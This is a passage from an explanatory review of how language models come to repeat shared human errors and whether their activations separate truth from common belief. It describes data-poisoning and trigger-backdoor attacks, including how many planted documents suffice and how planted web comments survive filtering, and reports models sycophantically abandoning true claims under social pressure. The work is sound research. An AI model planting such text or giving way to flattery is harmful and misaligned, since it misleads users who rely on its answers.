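Ravfogel and colleagues did not test false examples that follow a consistent alternative set of facts. A model could memorise both sets of facts and learn which examples go together, but nothing in the examples would identify the true set. Krestnikov found the same difficulty with false rules in mathematics.

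There is some evidence that the process also occurs outside the artificial corpus. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences about real people and places memorised facts first and separated true from false later. But the researchers had again paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

In Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text, the two phases overlapped. Its recall of facts rose from under 1% after 1,000 training steps to 88% after 143,000. Over the same period, it became less certain after false statements than after true ones, by a growing margin. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, so large models may distinguish true from false statements by another mechanism. To extend the explanation to large models, researchers would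 need to identify that mechanism and test whether it still works when the false statements are popular and consistent.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models learn what is true or only what sounds true. The model first sees examples where truth and plausibility agree, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then judges claims where they differ, including common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, so more training on text did not steadily make them better at telling the two apart.

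## How do shared human errors reach a model's answers?

Unlike artificial training text, where researchers decide which errors to include, a real corpus contains errors that nobody chose. Errors reach a model in several ways, some long before training begins and some after pretraining ends.

### What never gets written

A corpus can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because people don't write down everything that happens. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, each trial has a 5% chance of a positive result, so about five come out positive. If journals publish those five but only five of the 95 negative trials, half the published results will be positive, even though no researcher lied or made a mistake.

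Selective publication makes a positive result much weaker evidence that a drug works. Suppose an effective drug gives a positive result in 80% of trials, and journals again publish every positive result and one negative result in 19. Of 100 trials, journals publish the 80 positive ones and about one negative one, so 99% of the published trials are positive. If journals published everything, then by Bayes' rule a positive trial would multiply the odds that the drug works by 80/5, or 16. With selective publication, a positive result in a randomly chosen published trial multiplies them by only 99/50, or about 2.

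A reader who knew the publication rates could correct for the unpublished trials. If one in 19 negative trials is published, five published ones imply 95 in all. But the papers don't give those rates. Registries, where researchers announce a trial before it starts, at least show how many trials are missing. If researchers also had to report every result, the share of reported trials that are positive would fall from 50% to 5% in this example. A model would benefit only if the registry entries were in its corpus and it connected them with the papers.

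Governments also select what gets written. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how state-coordinated media affect models. One was an audit of 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about each country's politics, in that language and in English. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that the less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power.

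This correlation could have other causes, since countries with closed media differ from others in many ways. The project therefore also looked for state-coordinated text in open training corpora and ran pretraining experiments. A user can easily check an answer by asking the same question in English, but this only helps if people outside the country have written about the matter.

### Repeating popular misconceptions

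When most people who write about a question get it wrong, a model can be wrong simply because it has learned its corpus well. *TruthfulQA* calls this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. Its designers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles often. They tried these on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and discarded the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

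The best model tested in 2021 answered 58% of the questions in TruthfulQA truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the web. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded in the same way, so the wording does not explain why they were less truthful.

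Two features of the test made the trend look worse. The scoring counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favoured small models that gave uninformative answers. The designers had also filtered more than half of the questions against the largest GPT-3, so the set may include questions that were hard for that model for reasons other than shared human errors.

The trend did not last. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4 still answered fewer than 60% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly. But *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human level on a revised version from 2025, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. Much stronger models have appeared since. Post-training probably explains a good part of the improvement, since Joshi and colleagues made a model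 much more truthful on unseen questions just by training it on truthful answers.

Critics doubt that such scores measure truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. The designers produced the revised version in response, but it has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contain. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, also without access to the questions, where guessing would give 50%. Negative words were the most useful clue, since "no" is so often the right answer. Namjoo and colleagues released a set of 476 of the 790 questions on which the six features are almost useless.

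TruthfulQA's answer key is itself drawn from human testimony. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one reader pointed out that 60% of the sources for the true answers are Wikipedia pages. One of the test's designers conceded that there are mistakes but replied that the critics had identified only one disputed question. An outside researcher whom the designers asked to check 100 questions disagreed with the key on 7 of them, so a difference of a few points between two strong models means little. The test also can't detect a misconception that its designers and their sources share.

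### Planted falsehoods

People sometimes spread falsehoods on purpose. On 15 March 2024, two posts on the blogging site Medium described bixonimania, an eye disease that does not exist. Two preprints, papers that had not gone through peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). Their lead author was invented, and one included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already treating the disease as real in April. The first posts were then less than seven weeks old, probably too recent to be in the training data, so Copilot had most likely found them by searching the web.

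The hoax also fooled people. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. A chatbot that found this paper would have seemed to have independent, peer-reviewed confirmation of the disease.

Propagandists work on a much larger scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill models' training data than to reach human readers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly reprint Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so they amount to very few independent sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims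 in 33% of their answers.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to corrupt a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the training text included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models much harder to attack.

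Souly and colleagues taught the models to react to a trigger, not to hold a false belief. Ordinary text doesn't show what should follow the trigger, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. Thousands of accurate pages would contradict a lie about a well-known vaccine. A lie about an unknown disease would meet little contradiction, so it might need as few planted documents as the trigger did, but the experiment did not test this.

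Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of web pages had comment sections.
- 71.9% of comments survived when a program extracted the text of the page.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

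The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus, which automated posting makes feasible. The filters discard most pages with comments, but they do not detect lies. Pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Graf and colleagues also measured how planted text affects models trained on it. The planted comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than an untouched model did. Post-training on ordinary examples of good answers removed most of the visible effect, at least for preferences between brands. The difference fell to 2.6 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model, which had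 65 million parameters.

Developers can also remove known propaganda before training. The training data for TildeOpen, a model for European languages, excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. This keeps out the network's own pages, but not the same claims on unlisted sites.

### When good sources are missing

NewsGuard's 33% may be a misleading measure of how well the propaganda works. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, asked repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third of them presented it as one side of conflicting reports. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions,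 for wording them to get round the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it.

The models cited Pravda sites almost only in response to narrow questions on which mainstream outlets had written little, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that a *data void*, a topic without good sources, caused the citations, rather than a successful attempt to influence the models. If such an attempt had worked, they argue, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

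That argument is not decisive, because planted text should also have the most effect where it has the least competition. Lawfare describes propagandists who exploit data voids by spreading a story across fringe sites until it dominates what a chatbot can find. The evidence shows that planting is much less effective when good sources exist. The bixonimania hoax succeeded where it had no competition, since nobody had any reason to write that an unheard-of disease was not real. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, which a chatbot can find as easily as the hoax.

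The best remedy is therefore often to publish accurate information before anyone asks for it. Chatbots have also become better at using what they find. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

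### Corrections that do not reach the answer

When a journal retracts a paper, copies of the original remain in archives and other pages continue to rely on it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without access to the web, the models wrongly said that 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers had not been retracted. All three were wrong about 125 of the papers, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent, so asking a second model would seldom have helped.

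The models had learned something about retractions, because they labeled 12% to 18% of the retracted papers as retracted but almost none of the 34,000 sound ones. They often seemed not to use this information, and replied only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. They also could not have worked out on their own which papers deserved retraction, because they reported clear errors in most ordinary published articles when asked to look for them.

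A correction works much better when it is attached to the claim. Three papers in Thelwall's larger collection had titles that began with "RETRACTED", and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. The test was very small, but journals could easily label every copy they control. A model that searches the web can also look up a paper's status, but this helps only if it does so.

A label may not help if it appears only in the training data. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared a model trained on insecure computer code presented as correct with one trained on the same code surrounded by warnings such as "do not use", and concluded that training with the warnings still taught the model to write the insecure code. One likely reason is that the model learns to write both the code and the warning, and may later produce the code without the warning. Training on sentences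 that begin "It is false that" could similarly teach a model to repeat the false claims without the label, although code differs from statements of fact.

Models also make mistakes with negation when they answer questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of answers were the same as without the "not". Models can give these wrong answers even when parts of the network process the negation correctly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that later parts of the network override the correct processing with a simple association, and that switching off those later parts greatly improved accuracy. Yoon and colleagues reduced the failures with further training that penalises a model for keeping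 its original answer.

Corrections can work in training if they include what actually happened. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires but charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on these posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Training on corrected versions of the same posts reduced this to 3, close to the 1 found after training on unrelated text.

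Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed most of them. In a further test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the cases "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the false figure of 183 but described the charges correctly led to no such claims.

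Repairing a model that has already learned a falsehood is harder. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models then favoured the false capital at least 95% of the time. The researchers also tested the models in a game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The false training had much less effect in this game, where it raised the share of picks that were the false capital by between 1.7 and 14.4 percentage points.

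Tian and Rizoiu then tried two repairs. After further training on text that left out the false statements, the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements corrected the model's direct answers, and it favoured the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But in the game it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that had the same extra training but had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4%.

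The repaired model seldom picked the false capital, and its yes-or-no answers were close to guesses. The retraining seems to have damaged its ability to use the facts rather than preserved the old falsehood. In a real corpus, false statements would usually appear alongside true ones instead of replacing them. When the training data was mixed this way, the harm was much smaller, and the repaired model scored 82.7%. Even so, a developer who tested only the direct answers would have concluded that the repair had worked on both models.

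### Approval from raters and users

When raters in post-training choose between two answers, those who believe a misconception will tend to prefer the one that repeats it. This can do more than preserve the error. In a common form of this training, the odds that the model gives one answer over another become

odds before × (raters who prefer it ÷ raters who prefer the other)^(1/*β*)

where *β* sets how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the pretrained model gives a popular falsehood with a probability of 80%, or odds of 4, and 80% of raters prefer it too. If *β* is 0.5, the new odds are 4 × 4², or 64, and the model now gives the falsehood 98% of the time. Pretraining would have left the minority view with a fifth of the answers.

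If raters look up the answer first, and only 30% of them still prefer the falsehood, its probability in this example falls sharply, to 42%. This helps only when the sources they consult are right. Doctors in 1980 could have looked up the cause of ulcers and still preferred the wrong answer.

Raters can also teach a model sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is talking to it. Earlier research by Sharma and others found sycophancy widespread in models trained on human ratings, probably because raters liked answers that agreed with them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how far it goes, using five claims that hardly anyone disputes, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They put models through 20-turn conversations that used appeals to friendship and general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but offered no evidence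 against the claims.

All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave up a claim or suspended judgement on it, usually within three to eight turns. One version of DeepSeek declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Eight newer models, from February 2026, took longer to give way. Some rejected the appeals to friendship, but all gave way in at least one case once the user argued that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data. In Nozick's terms, these models fail the second condition because they stop asserting a claim that is still true, for reasons unrelated to the facts.

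The study shows that such conversations exist but does not show that they are common. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it agreed or suspended judgement in any of five attempts. They did not test people. Developers now train against sycophancy directly, which may explain the newer models' resistance, but the study was not designed to measure how much that training contributed.

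Ordinary users are more likely to mislead a model by accident than on purpose. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models with 300 requests that assume something false, such as a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, though it was released in 2023. Models often carried out these requests without correcting errors they could identify when asked separately. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models do object, they often mix the correction with agreement, so a reader may miss it. They also objected less to an error when the user credited it to a textbook rather than a friend. Trusting textbooks more is sensible on most subjects, but it makes models less likely to challenge the errors that textbooks share. A user who suspects a mistake can do better by asking the model whether the claim is true before giving it a task that depends on the claim.

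### Model text in the corpus

People publish what models write, and developers train later models on it. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of about three million research articles from 2024 for 12 words that models are known to overuse, and found at least one of them in 8.1% of the articles. This is only a rough guide to how much text comes from models, because people use these words too, a model can write without them, and many authors use a model only to translate or polish their own findings.

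How training on model output affects truth depends on how models choose their answers. Suppose 60% of the texts on some question give a false answer, and a model always gives the most common one. If its output makes up a fifth of the next corpus, and the rest keeps the previous corpus's mixture, the false answer's share rises to 68%. After five rounds in total, it reaches 87%. A model that reproduced the original proportions would leave the share at 60%. If the most common answer were true, the same process would increase its share instead.

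New human writing limits the damage. If people uninfluenced by models write four-fifths of every new corpus, and 60% of them are still wrong, the falsehood's share stays at 68% however many rounds follow. The limit disappears if people start getting their answers from chatbots. The *Cureus* paper might be an example, if its mention of bixonimania came from a chatbot.

Feedback can also remove rare information. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a little-known fact, and a model that reproduces this rate writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained on those texts alone could not learn it. Researchers call the gradual loss of such material *model collapse*. Keeping the original documents in the corpus prevents this particular loss, because the fact remains available in every round of training.

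Developers deliberately add some model-written text to training data, for example by having a model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style. Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting would remove planted text. It removed strings of gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived in the model's wording, without the clumsy style that might have made them easier to spot.

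## Does a model represent truth separately from what people would say?

Models often go along with a false assumption in a request even though they can identify the error when asked directly. Their answers can therefore leave out correct information they have learned. Researchers have tried to recover such information from the numbers a model computes as it reads a statement. If those numbers differ between true and false statements, researchers might be able to use them to identify the truth even when the model repeats a popular mistake. But the numbers might differ only between statements that people accept and statements that people reject.

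### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 activations per token. The activations at a sentence's full stop can carry information about the whole sentence.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations, without changing the model. They label statements as true or false, run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on new statements.

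If we picture each statement as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction. The name implies that the direction represents truth, but any property that the true statements in the training set have and the false ones lack would produce the same result.

### Searching without labels

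In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels, which contain human mistakes. They used the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1.

Their method turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives these the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training reduces the penalty

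(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a penalty of 1.13, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The penalty doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals.

The trained probe sorts questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". The three-source formula was similarly ambiguous because accuracies of 90% and 10% fitted the data equally well. Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

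Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe remained at least as accurate as before. The model seemed to still represent the right answers internally while giving wrong ones. However, Burns and colleagues note that starting prompts with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

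### Other things that are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this penalty cannot single out truth, because a probe can achieve the lowest possible penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero.

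The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead.

Another experiment introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each text included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, attributed to her. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's own sentiment.

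In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it did not give her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

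Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, the probes could have succeeded by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. That explanation doesn't apply to the company experiment, because the final text contained no opinion to match.

There is also a general reason to expect models to represent what people believe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can better predict internet text if it can infer what a political group, a culture or a famous person would think. Such beliefs are often consistent. A doctor in 1980 who thought that stress caused most ulcers would have rejected the claim that it did not, so a search for consistency could find medical opinion as easily as the truth.

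*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) adds that requiring a probe to obey every law of probability would exclude some of these alternatives but would not come close to isolating truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the method of Burns and colleagues on simple sentences and their negations, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. The method's accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had usually learned to detect the word "not".

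### Probes trained with labels

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, each labelled true or false. Hardly anyone would dispute the labels. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. These subjects have little in common, so the probes had probably found something general.

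A probe that appears to detect truth could instead be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in print. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, and worse overall than probes trained on true and false statements.

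Marks and Tegmark then shifted a model's activations along the truth direction, or against it, while the model judged statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true statements seem false. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. Changing a model's judgement in this way is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

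Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements they tested cannot be used to distinguish truth from common belief. For example, nearly everyone who knows where Paris is believes it is in France.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that labelled probes could also fail on simple changes of wording. Their probes were right on 69% to 97% of statements about subjects absent from the training data, but on only 37% to 41% of negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%. A probe that detects whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together would produce this pattern, because it would be right about the original sentence and wrong about its negation.

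The choice of layer may partly explain these failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on such statements, but they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they examined the last few layers of their model.

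### When a probe and an answer disagree

A model isn't necessarily lying when it gives a wrong answer and a probe gives the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of true and false statements, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about as good as guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The gap was smaller on science questions (84.1% for the model and 88.6% for the probe) and on general yes-or-no questions (61.8% and 62.5%).

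Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The exception was the true and false statements, but the probe also made many errors there. More often, at least one had low confidence. Some of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, since the model gave confident wrong answers to questions on which the probe gave a probability close to 50%. The probe and the model also did well on different questions, and combining their probabilities raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%.

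The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probes on two of the three datasets. These models had little of the hidden knowledge that the word "lying" suggests.

An accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can be right every time by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the resulting forecasts or act on them. To attribute a belief to a model, researchers would also need to show that the model uses the information the probe detects when it produces its answers.

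### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021, before most of this work. In their thought experiment, a model guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The model may have computed that the diamond is gone, but its predicted image will still show the diamond. To find out what the model has computed, the developers train a *reporter*, a system that receives the model's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

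Training on human labels could produce either the direct translator, which would report the theft, or the human simulator, which would report that nothing is wrong because the footage looks normal.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, so they tested each proposal by trying to imagine a situation in which it would fail. One proposal was to penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that imitating a person is more complicated than reading out an answer the model has already computed. But a very capable model might represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty would then favour imitation.

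A linear probe is too simple to compute what a person would think, so it can detect human opinion only if the model has already computed it. Pretraining rewards a model for doing so. The activations may therefore contain one direction for what is true and another for what people would say, and a probe's simplicity does little to ensure that it finds the direction for truth. If the training labels repeat common mistakes, Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe could fit them better by detecting what people commonly believe than by detecting what is true.

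Burns and colleagues present their method as a practical attempt at the same problem. It removes the incentive to copy mistakes in the labels, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that nothing in the method favours the truth.

### Claims that sound false but are true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* gives models a similar choice, between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, using prompts and without reading their activations. Each prompt contains obvious examples that fit both rules. The model then judges one of 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles, and its answer shows which rule it followed.

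The researchers tested copies of Olmo 3 and another open model, Apertus, saved at different points in pretraining. The models switched between the rules, sometimes very suddenly, even while their scores on ordinary tests remained stable. In a related test, the answers to the example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The largest Olmo 3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

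The researchers suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determines which one dominates. The model probably could answer both ways throughout while the balance between them changed, rather than forgetting how to subtract and relearning it within 40 billion tokens. If the same is true of truth and plausibility, a pretrained model may represent both, but a few obvious examples are not enough to make it reliably give the true answer.

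But passing the test would not show that a model fully tracks truth. Reference books state that silver is the better conductor, so a model could pass by following reference books over popular impressions. Such a model would also repeat the errors in reference books, such as those in the medical textbooks of 1980.

### How far truth probes carry over

Recent studies measure how well a probe works on topics it was not trained on. They usually report the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher.

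In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only because Tolkien wrote it. A probe that groups this statement with facts about the world may be detecting agreement with the accepted account rather than a general truth direction.

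The same probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answer to a science or mathematics question, then asked again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They tested whether the probes could detect when the model changed its answer to agree. Post-training partly caused the failure. In Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy after pretraining, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat models.

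Another test separated truth from what the user expected. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because this asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies. A probe that detected literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that detected whether the model had done what was expected would have scored close to 1. The factual probes scored about 0.55, so they detected neither reliably.

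A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe can fail on a new subject because it could not learn the general one from its training data. But a probe that succeeds on the dishonest-person test must rate false statements as honest there, so the general direction must represent something like honesty in context rather than literal truth. When the researchers used this direction to change a smaller model's answers to factual questions, the odds of the right answer over a wrong one fell by about 7%, whereas directions learned from single subjects raised them by about 5% on average.

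Poulis and colleagues found that probes also fail when a statement takes several steps to check. A probe trained on simple facts about cities did poorly on statements that list five cities and claim, for example, that exactly two are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three.

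Arithmetic can help separate truth from popular opinion. Almost nobody has ever written (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13, so there is no popular belief about it for a probe to detect. The probes were least reliable on sums like this and most reliable on the locations of cities, where truth and belief coincide. This could mean that the probes detect belief, or only that small models, with at most nine billion parameters, cannot do such sums in a single pass. Poulis and colleagues did not test the models' own answers, so either explanation is possible. But a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on simple facts about cities, which suggests a general direction for correctness rather than one for popularity.

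Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also made probes trained on two-step sums much better at telling true factual statements from false ones, with an average score of 0.96. A model may not fully evaluate a statement unless the prompt calls for it, and a probe cannot detect the result of an evaluation that the model has not done. A probe that must label every statement true or false also cannot show that this evaluation is missing. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories.

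### Separating "true" from "widely believed"

None of these experiments varies what is true and what people believe independently. Real misconceptions are a poor way to do it, because researchers can label only those that somebody has already corrected, and the corrections are probably in the corpus. An invented subject would avoid the problem. Suppose researchers write documents about a fictional tree. Some documents record the density of its wood, and many others simply state whether the wood floats. Wood floats in water if its density is below 1 gram per cubic centimetre. The researchers train four copies of one model on different versions of the documents, then apply a probe to the statement "This wood floats":

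| Measured density | What most documents say | Probe for truth | Probe for common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | It floats | True | True |
| 0.7 | It sinks | True | False |
| 1.2 | It floats | False | True |
| 1.2 | It sinks | False | False |

This applies Nozick's test to a probe. If the probe tracks truth, its reading should change when the density changes and stay the same when only the common opinion changes. The researchers would need hundreds of invented materials. They would also have to check that each model can recall the densities and apply the rule, because otherwise a probe that followed common opinion might only show that the model had never worked out the answer.

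The researchers should also train two probes. They would train the first on everyday statements, on which truth and belief agree, to find out what an ordinary truth probe detects. They would train the second on half of the invented materials, including those about which most documents are wrong, and test it on the other half. The second probe is necessary because, as the results of Ying and colleagues show, the everyday probe could fail even if the model has a separate direction for truth.

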